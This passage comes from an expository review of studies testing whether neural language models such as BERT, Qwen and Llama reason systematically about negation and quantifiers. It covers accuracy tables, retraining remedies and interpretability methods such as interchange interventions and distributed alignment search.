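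Geiger and colleagues applied this standard to sentences such as "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock". The subject and object could each have "every", "some", "no" or "not every", and the sentence could also contain a negation, adjectives and an adverb. They trained six networks on 500,000 sentence pairs, giving the correct relation for each pair and for its parts. The simple program learned the task perfectly from the same data.

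| Network | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| averages the word vectors | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| reads each sentence word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| reads word by word and compares words across sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| follows the tree of each sentence separately | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| follows one tree for both sentences | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| follows one tree, with a more powerful way of combining vectors | 99.9% | 90.3% |

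Guessing would score 33%. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the architecture is at fault. Three of the weaker networks compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, while MacCartney's method compares the sentences part by part. Doubling the size of the vectors made almost no difference.

This is the strongest evidence here for the architecture explanation, but it may not apply to BERT, which was not among the six networks. BERT reads both sentences together and compares their words repeatedly, so it does not have the same bottleneck. The right structure is also not enough by itself, since even the best network got about 10% of the new pairs wrong.

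### New combinations of quantifiers and replacements

In *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) tested BERT on new combinations of quantifiers and replacements. They used eight quantifiers, four upward monotone in both positions and four downward, and seven kinds of replacement, such as adding an adjective or a relative clause. The smallest training set paired one quantifier with every replacement and every quantifier with one replacement. The test used the remaining combinations.

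BERT scored about 75%, while two older kinds of network scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers added every replacement for one more upward and one more downward quantifier, BERT's accuracy rose to 100%. BERT therefore transferred what it had learned about replacements to other quantifiers, which is the kind of systematicity that the data explanation predicts.

The success depended on sentence structure. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers put an adverb such as "slowly" at the start of both sentences, although this does not change the label. It also fell when the replacement was in the object instead of the subject. BERT did only slightly better than chance on new combinations of two quantifiers when one was inside a relative clause.

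The researchers also tested whether BERT could apply the same rule more times than it had in training. For example, the sentence "Some animals which chased some cats which followed some dogs ran" has two embedded clauses. The table shows BERT's accuracy by the number of embedded clauses.

| Training sentences | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to one embedded clause | 100% | 100% | 75.2% | 55.0% | 49.9% |
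| up to two embedded clauses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.9% | 53.5% |
| exactly two embedded clauses | 49.6% | 49.8% | 100% | – | – |

BERT could partly handle one more clause than it had seen, but not two more. The training data included every combination of quantifiers at each depth, so missing combinations do not explain the decline. In the last row, BERT labelled the long sentences perfectly but did no better than chance on simple ones such as "Some dogs ran". This is even harder to reconcile with compositional reasoning, because a model that worked out the long sentences from their parts should also be able to handle the parts alone.

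After training on sentences with up to one extra clause, a network that followed the grammatical tree did somewhat better on sentences with one, scoring 86.4%. It scored 58.6% on sentences with two, so supplying the tree did not solve the problem either.

When Yanaka and colleagues added ordinary data from MultiNLI to the first training set, BERT's accuracy on sentences with two embedded clauses fell from 75.2% to 67.8%. The new errors tended to be on entailments whose hypotheses contained extra words, which a model relying on word overlap would also get wrong. The original data and the model's limited ability to generalize can therefore both contribute to a failure.

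### Remedies for negation

Hosseini and colleagues created BERTNOT to improve how BERT handles negation before fine-tuning on NLI. They gave BERT a sentence such as "Humans have a rational soul", followed by "Humans do not have a rational" and a blank, and trained it to make "soul" less likely in the blank. The training penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted word, so it grows as p approaches 1. In other examples, they repeated the sentence without negation and trained BERT to keep its original predictions.

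Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia. In one task, the model had to tell the real second sentence from a version with the opposite polarity. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" can precede "It didn't display any images", but not "It displayed some images". Unlike BERTNOT's training, this task requires the model to decide whether a negation fits the context.

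Both studies then fine-tuned the models on ordinary NLI data and tested them on Hossain and colleagues' pairs with added "not".

| Model | RTE | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, in Hosseini and colleagues' study | 65.5% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| BERTNOT | 74.5% | 46.0% | 60.9% |
| BERT, in Rezaei and Blanco's study | 52.7% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| BERT with polarity training | 74.5% | 47.4% | 65.0% |
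| larger BERT | 53.4% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| larger BERT with polarity training | 78.9% | 52.7% | 67.7% |
| larger RoBERTa | 84.7% | 56.0% | 69.9% |
| larger RoBERTa with polarity training | 87.2% | 56.5% | 69.9% |
| always the most common label | 78.9% | 56.5% | 39.3% |

Only RoBERTa did better on RTE than a system that always answers "no entailment", so the gains there are less impressive than they look. On SNLI, no model in the table did better than always choosing the most common label. The two studies' RTE scores for BERT without extra training also differ by almost 13 points, which is more than BERTNOT's gain.

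The small gains on SNLI and MultiNLI do not show which explanation is right. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on these large datasets made BERTNOT forget what it had learned about negation, which would mean the data were partly at fault. But the extra training taught the models which words or sentences fit after a negation, not how negation changes entailment, so it may have been the wrong remedy. Training on ScoNe's pairs, which do show how negation affects entailment, raised DeBERTa's accuracy to 100% on new pairs of the same types.

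### From one-step inferences to syllogisms

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two small language models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained the models on IIBench's one-step inferences, on two-premise syllogisms, or on both.

| Training data | Qwen, one-step | Qwen, syllogisms | Llama, one-step | Llama, syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.3% | 35.0% | 31.3% | 33.5% |
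| one-step inferences | 91.4% | 32.1% | 90.5% | 31.9% |
| syllogisms | 33.8% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| both | 78.9% | 79.8% | 79.1% | 79.0% |

Both models learned whichever skill they were trained on, but training on one-step inferences did not improve their syllogism scores. Adding one-step inferences to the syllogism training also made little difference, raising Qwen's syllogism score by 2.7 points and lowering Llama's by 1.9.

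This casts doubt on Jiang and colleagues' claim that one-step inference is a foundation for other logical reasoning. They base the claim partly on a correlation of up to 0.98 between models' scores on IIBench and on other reasoning tests, but stronger models could simply be better at both. They also cite the gains both models made on seven other benchmarks after one-step training, but 10 of those 14 gains were below 4 points. Judging by the scores, each benchmark probably had about 300 questions, so the 95% interval around a single score would extend more than 5 points either way.

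The rapid learning supports the explanation that the training data were at fault, for each skill taken separately. The lack of transfer is only weak evidence against the architecture, because one-step examples never show how to combine two premises. By Geiger and colleagues' standard, syllogisms would not be a fair test of what the models learned from those examples.

### Symbolic rules and step-by-step reasoning

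Programs such as *MonaLog* use a handwritten rule for combining directions. They can apply it to any number of embedded clauses, given the correct grammatical tree and the relations between the words. Yanaka and colleagues used such rules to label the pairs in their 2020 experiment. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, produced the same label for every pair.

The disadvantage is that people have to supply the knowledge. Bowman notes that MacCartney's system, NatLog, needs explicit tables for dozens of kinds of edit. Even so, its rules do not cover constructions such as ellipsis.

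Hybrid systems try to combine the strengths of rules and learning. HELP and the fragments from Richardson and colleagues use rules to generate training data, so the labels are correct, but the network may not learn the rule behind them. Geiger and colleagues' two best networks have the structure built in and learn how to combine the parts. They generalized better than the other four networks, but they need matching trees for both sentences, so they are cumbersome to use on ordinary text.

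A model can also apply a rule repeatedly by reasoning step by step. For "No student who read every book failed", it can write down that "every" puts "book" in a downward position, and then that "no" reverses the direction. Each step is a simple inference of the kind BERT learned easily. On IIBench's transformations, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did far better than GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering. The written steps may have helped, but the models also differ in their training, so the comparison cannot show how much.

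Testers usually cannot retrain these models or check which combinations they have already seen. They could instead invent a quantifier, define it in the prompt (for example, "blim dogs bark" means "at most two dogs do not bark"), and nest it inside more and more clauses. They could then compare the same model's accuracy with and without written reasoning steps. If accuracy stayed high only with the steps, the model has probably learned the rule but cannot apply it repeatedly without writing down the intermediate results.

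## Looking inside a model to see how it reaches a label

A model that labels "Ann is not moving" as entailing "Ann is not dancing" may have used the fact that dancing is a way of moving, then reversed the direction of entailment because of "not". It may instead have memorised that "not moving" goes with "not dancing", which would produce the same label. Correct labels on new combinations make memorisation a less likely explanation but cannot rule out every other explanation, so researchers also examine and alter models' internal states.

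### What a test score can establish

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that most tests of systematicity measure only behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations. If a model could pass a test without being systematic, a high score doesn't show that its representations are systematic.

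| Does passing require systematic behaviour? | Result | What follows about the model's representations |
|---|---|---|
| no | pass or fail | nothing |
| yes | pass | They are probably structured. If they are not, the model is a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn. |
| yes | fail | Either they lack structure, or another part of the model prevents it from using them. |

Psychologists have had trouble with unsuitable tests too. Certain animals seemed to understand "same" and "different" in one matching task, but later experiments showed that some of them were responding to how much the items varied.

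A failed test can also mislead, because a model might represent the scope of "not" correctly and still give the wrong label if a later part of the network overrides it. Researchers can't detect either problem from the labels alone.

### Copying part of one computation into another

The procedure that Geiger and colleagues described for pairs with one changed word is a short algorithm whose only labels are entailment and neutral.

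1. Determine whether the premise's word is more specific or more general than the hypothesis's word.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the result.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result is now "more specific", and "neutral" otherwise.

If a model works this way, some part of its internal state must hold the result of step 1. An interchange intervention tests a guess about which part that is:

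1. Run the model on one pair, called the base, and note the label.
2. Run it on another pair, called the source, and save the part of its state that supposedly holds the relation between the words.
3. Run the base again, but replace that part of its state with the saved one and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the new label is the one the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

Suppose the base has the premise "Ann is not moving" and the hypothesis "Ann is not dancing". "Moving" is more general than "dancing", but "not" reverses this relation, so the label is entailment. If the source has the premise "Ann is dancing" and the hypothesis "Ann is moving", the copied relation is "more specific". The "not" in the base reverses it to "more general", so the label should change to neutral.

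Both of these pairs are entailments, so a model that copied the source's answer would not change its label. The table compares the two possibilities for three sources paired with the same base.

| Source premise | Source hypothesis | Source label | New label if the copied state holds the word relation | New label if it holds the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is dancing. | Ann is moving. | entailment | neutral | entailment |
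| Ann is moving. | Ann is dancing. | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| Ann is not dancing. | Ann is not moving. | neutral | neutral | neutral |

Sources like the last one are useless for separating the two explanations, so a good experiment needs many different combinations of base and source.

### MoNLI before and after fine-tuning

Geiger and colleagues built the dataset MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI) for this purpose. They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They used each pair in both directions, so half of the 2,678 items are entailments and half are neutral. In 1,202 of them, the noun is in the scope of "not".

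They first tested four models trained on SNLI. They then fine-tuned each model on some of the negated pairs and tested it on negated pairs with different nouns.

| Model | SNLI, before | Affirmative pairs, before | Negated pairs, before | SNLI, after | Negated pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds up word vectors | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
| reads each sentence word by word | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 93.5% |
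| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

Before fine-tuning, BERT got almost every affirmative pair right and almost every negated pair wrong, as it would if it ignored "not". It had little chance to learn otherwise from SNLI, where only 38 examples have a negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000, but adding it to the training data barely changed the results. Labeling most of those examples probably does not require reversing the direction of entailment.

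The scores after fine-tuning could reflect systematicity, because the models had to apply "not" to nouns they had not seen with it during fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning and the test used only negated pairs, so a model could also score well by reversing the direction of entailment in every sentence, with or without "not". Even the model that ignores word order scored 95.5%. BERT's steady score on SNLI makes this explanation less likely for BERT, but few SNLI pairs have a label that depends on a single noun. The test was also narrow, because 152 of its 200 pairs had "dog" or "building" as the more specific word. Geiger and colleagues regard the scores as weak evidence about what happens inside the models.

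### How far BERT follows the algorithm

This version of BERT updates its vectors in 12 steps, called layers. Geiger and colleagues looked at three positions in each layer: the two changed nouns and the special first token, from which BERT produces its label. This gave 36 places where BERT might store the relation between the nouns.

They started with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's vectors. The probes could identify the relation between the nouns at 34 of the 36 places. This shows that the information is present almost everywhere, but not that BERT uses it in any particular place.

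Interchange interventions can show whether BERT uses the entailment relation between the premise's noun and the hypothesis's noun. Testing every pair of MoNLI items at all 36 places in the model would have taken too long, so the researchers chose the most promising place, the hypothesis's noun in the third layer. They ran about 7 million interventions there, using every item as the base with every item as the source.

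They found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 items within which every intervention had the predicted effect. These groups contain 245 items in total, or 9% of MoNLI. If the interventions had random effects, even a group of 20 would be extremely unlikely. But that calculation assumes the results are independent. Similar words have similar vectors, so some large groups are less surprising than the calculation implies. The largest group involves only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the dataset.

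BERT therefore follows the algorithm at least within certain families of words. It could follow it more widely, because the search may have missed the largest groups, and BERT might store the relation in different places for different sentences.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues extended the method to sentences with several quantifiers, such as "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock". They tested whether models follow a natural-logic program that combines relations step by step up the grammatical tree. They found parts of this structure in a BERT-based model but none in a simpler network. This is some of the most direct evidence that a transformer can learn intermediate steps for quantifiers, though the model was fine-tuned on artificial sentences of this kind.

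### Copying directions instead of whole vectors

Replacing an entire vector also replaces any unrelated information in it, and replacing single neurons can miss information that is spread over several. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. Copying either neuron's value affects both a and b, while copying only the value along the direction in which the two neurons rise equally changes a but not b.

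Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to find such directions, called distributed alignment search (DAS). Let h be the base's vector, h' the source's, and B a matrix whose columns are the directions to copy. The intervention replaces h with

h + BBᵀ(h' − h).

The search leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only B to maximize the intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions that give the label the algorithm predicts.

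The researchers applied DAS to a BERT model that had learned MoNLI perfectly. In the ninth layer, they found one set of directions for the presence of "not" and another for the relation between the nouns, with an intervention accuracy of 100%. The best match using whole neurons reached only 51%.

This result is weaker evidence that BERT had learned the algorithm than it looks, because a further search separated the directions that seemed to hold the relation into two sets, one for the identity of each noun, with an accuracy of up to 98%. At that point, BERT had apparently stored both nouns but not yet compared them. Copying "dog" and "animal" together has the same effect on the label as copying the fact that dogs are animals, so the first result is consistent with either.

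DAS can also find patterns that the model did not learn. The researchers ran it on untrained networks with random connections and found that it gained more control over the output as the hidden layers grew much larger than the input. High intervention accuracy is therefore more convincing when it holds for new examples and for controls that the search did not optimise.

### Matching events and comparing polarity

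Doan and colleagues used DAS in 2026 to study language models not specifically trained on the task. Each input contained one or three premises and a hypothesis, all about simple events such as "Jack visited PlaceA". They proposed that a model first looks for a premise about the same event as the hypothesis, and then compares the polarity of the two sentences.

Let pᵢ be the polarity of premise i and q the polarity of the hypothesis, where +1 means affirmative and −1 means negative. Let mᵢ be 1 if premise i has the same subject, verb and object as the hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. Then

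- ρᵢ = pᵢq is the relative polarity, which is +1 if the polarities agree and −1 if they differ.
- r = m₁ρ₁ + m₂ρ₂ + … is the result, assuming that at most one premise matches.

The label is entailment if r = 1, contradiction if r = −1 and neutral if r = 0. For the premise "Jack did not visit PlaceA" and the hypothesis "Jack visited PlaceA", p is −1, q is +1 and m is 1, so r is −1 and the label is contradiction. If the hypothesis is "Jack visited PlaceB", m is 0 and the label is neutral, whatever the polarities are.

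The researchers tested seven open models on pairs about the same event, pairs about different events, and sets of three premises in which exactly one matched.

| Model | Same event | Different events | One match among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
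| Granite 4.1, 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Four of the seven models scored below 60% when the events were different. Gemma 2 and Llama answered "true" almost every time, so their scores are weak evidence of how they handle negation. The results from OLMo and Granite are more informative, because these models usually compared polarities correctly but often made this comparison even when the events were different.

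Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini behaved as the equations predict. Adding or removing "not" changed Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much in the matching premise as in an irrelevant one, and Phi-4 Mini's 15 times as much.

Doan and colleagues then used DAS to look for each quantity inside these two models. To check that they had found the right one, they used base and source inputs for which different quantities predict different labels. Suppose both sentences are affirmative in the base and negative in the source. The relative polarity is the same, so copying it should leave the label unchanged, but copying only the hypothesis's polarity should reverse the label. The table gives the lowest accuracy across all these controls, at the end of the hypothesis and just before the model's answer.

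| Quantity | Qwen3-8B, end of hypothesis | Qwen3-8B, before answer | Phi-4 Mini, end of hypothesis | Phi-4 Mini, before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polarity of the premise | 70.2% | 15.3% | 68.3% | 41.7% |
| polarity of the hypothesis | 88.1% | 13.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| relative polarity | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| whether the events match | 90.7% | 62.9% | 88.4% | 68.9% |

The separate polarities of the two sentences are easiest to find while the model is reading them and mostly fade before it answers, but their relative polarity persists. This is consistent with the model first working out each polarity and then comparing them. However, when the events match, a relative polarity of +1 always means "true" and −1 always means "false", so the directions that seem to represent relative polarity may just represent the model's decision.

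The researchers also tested whether the two final quantities work together. They started with a hypothesis about an event that was not in any of the premises, so the correct label was neutral. They then copied in the "match" signal from one source and relative polarity from another, which was itself neutral. Copying both produced the predicted "true" or "false" label in 92–99% of cases for Qwen, and in 92% ("true") and 63% ("false") for Phi-4 Mini. Copying only one did so in at most 12.5% of cases.

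In another experiment, copying relative polarity from a source with mismatched events into a base with matching events nearly always reversed the label. Even when both supposedly had the same value, so the label should not have changed, it stayed the same in at most 13.5% of cases. One likely reason is that during the search, sources with mismatched events appeared with matching bases only when the label had to reverse. The directions may therefore represent something different when the events do not match, and the experiments do not establish that the models literally multiply the two quantities.

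### From artificial events to MultiNLI

The directions for relative polarity did not depend on the exact wording of the negation. Doan and colleagues found them using only sentences with "did not", but the directions also worked at least 98% of the time when copied into sentences with other negations, such as "never", "failed to" or "it is not the case that".

The researchers also tried the directions on 620 pairs based on MultiNLI. The pairs form 155 groups of four, with "not" in neither sentence, in one of them, or in both. Qwen labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly but got all four right in only 54.8% of the groups. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%.

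Copying the opposite relative polarity reversed the preference between "true" and "false" in 91.4% of cases for Qwen and 84.6% for Phi-4 Mini. The signal for matching events transferred less well. Copying it changed a neutral answer to "true" or "false" in about 65% of cases, and changed a "true" or "false" answer to neutral in 77.9% of cases for Qwen and 88.9% for Phi-4 Mini.

The choice of groups limits what this transfer can show. In all 155 groups, a pair is an entailment when "not" is in both sentences or in neither, and a contradiction when it is in only one. For comparison, the researchers also used 101 groups in which all four pairs are neutral. "Ann is dancing" and "Ann is moving" would not fit in either set, because adding "not" to both turns an entailment into a neutral pair. The selection therefore leaves out the cases in which negation reverses the direction of entailment, which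 MoNLI was designed to test.

### Correct information and a wrong answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* provides evidence that models can process a negation and still produce output that doesn't reflect it. The test used 648 incomplete sentences, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", each with an affirmative version. It compared the model's scores for a right and a wrong next word.

"Sensitivity" in the table is the share of sentences in which adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction, even if the model still preferred the wrong word. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers disabled the attention heads in the later layers, which stopped those heads from bringing in information from most other words.

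| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

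Guessing would score 50%. Disabling attention in the late layers raised every model's score by 8 to 21 points, so those layers were promoting words that usually go with "fly", such as "bird", despite the negation. Vegner and colleagues warn that a later component can hide an earlier one's result, as happened here.

It explains only some of the errors, since the models still got about a third of the negated sentences wrong. The gains are also somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences they used to measure the gains. Sensitivity is also a lenient measure, since a model counts as sensitive if it scores "bird" slightly lower after "cannot fly" than after "can fly", even if it is far from choosing the right word.

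The researchers traced the helpful part of the computation in Llama and Mistral. Early layers carry information about "not" to the phrase it negates, and middle layers then pass on something like the meaning of the negated phrase. For "not gas", they promote the word "solid". In more than 80% of examples, another language model judged that at least one of the words these layers promoted most strongly was related to the negated meaning. The layers clearly suppressed words related to the original meaning in only about 30% of examples.

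Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, found that negation mainly weakened the original answer and strengthened a leading alternative. Both accounts could be right, because the two studies used different models and questions, and a phrase such as "not gas" has more obvious alternatives than "not the capital of Spain".

### Finding "not" and finding its scope

To label a pair correctly, a model has to detect a negation and determine what it applies to, which is called its scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested these abilities separately in two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, using sentences from online reviews. Each prompt had ten solved examples and no instructions. In "I do not call customer service often", for example, the model had to identify the scope of "not" in one of four formats.

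| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| mark each token with 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Scores vary greatly across the four formats, even though the same knowledge of scope should be enough for all of them. Part of the difficulty evidently came from producing the format.

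Yanaka and Yamamoto then looked for a reusable representation of each task. They extracted a vector from the model's internal state while it processed the solved examples, and inserted that vector while the model processed a new sentence without examples. If the vector represents the task, the model should perform the task on the new sentence. They used only sentences the model had already handled correctly with examples, so failures would not simply be due to hard sentences.

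For finding the negation word, the vectors restored up to 90% of GPT-J's correct answers and 80% of Qwen's. For scope, they restored between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the format and the kind of vector.

Spotting "not", "no" or "n't" requires little more than recognising a few words, while scope depends on the sentence's structure. One would expect this contrast from models that lack a general representation of scope. But most of the scope formats also require longer answers, which a single vector may not be able to guide. The last-word format avoids this problem, yet the vectors had little effect on GPT-J there too, so answer length is probably not the only cause.

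### Extending the method to quantifiers

The detailed internal analyses in the 2026 studies used open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Larger models may work differently, and outsiders cannot run such experiments on commercial models whose internal states are inaccessible. The sentences in these studies are mostly simple, and none of the studies focuses on quantifiers. Doan and colleagues note that their equations give the wrong label for "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA". The equations predict neutral because the subjects differ and so the events do not match, but the correct label is contradiction.

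An interchange intervention could test whether a model represents the direction of a position. The base could be the pair "All dogs bark" and "All puppies bark", and the source the pair "Some cats sleep" and "Some animals sleep". Both pairs are entailments, but the restrictor is a downward position after "all" and an upward one after "some". If the experimenter copies only the direction from the source into the base, the base's label should change to neutral, because replacing "dogs" with "puppies" is not valid in an upward position. If the model had stored only the final answer, the label would remain "entailment".

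A harder test could use sentences such as "No student who read every book failed". An experimenter could change the direction contributed by "every" and check whether the model still applies the reversal from "no". Success with new quantifiers and nouns would be much better evidence of compositional reasoning than the correct label alone.
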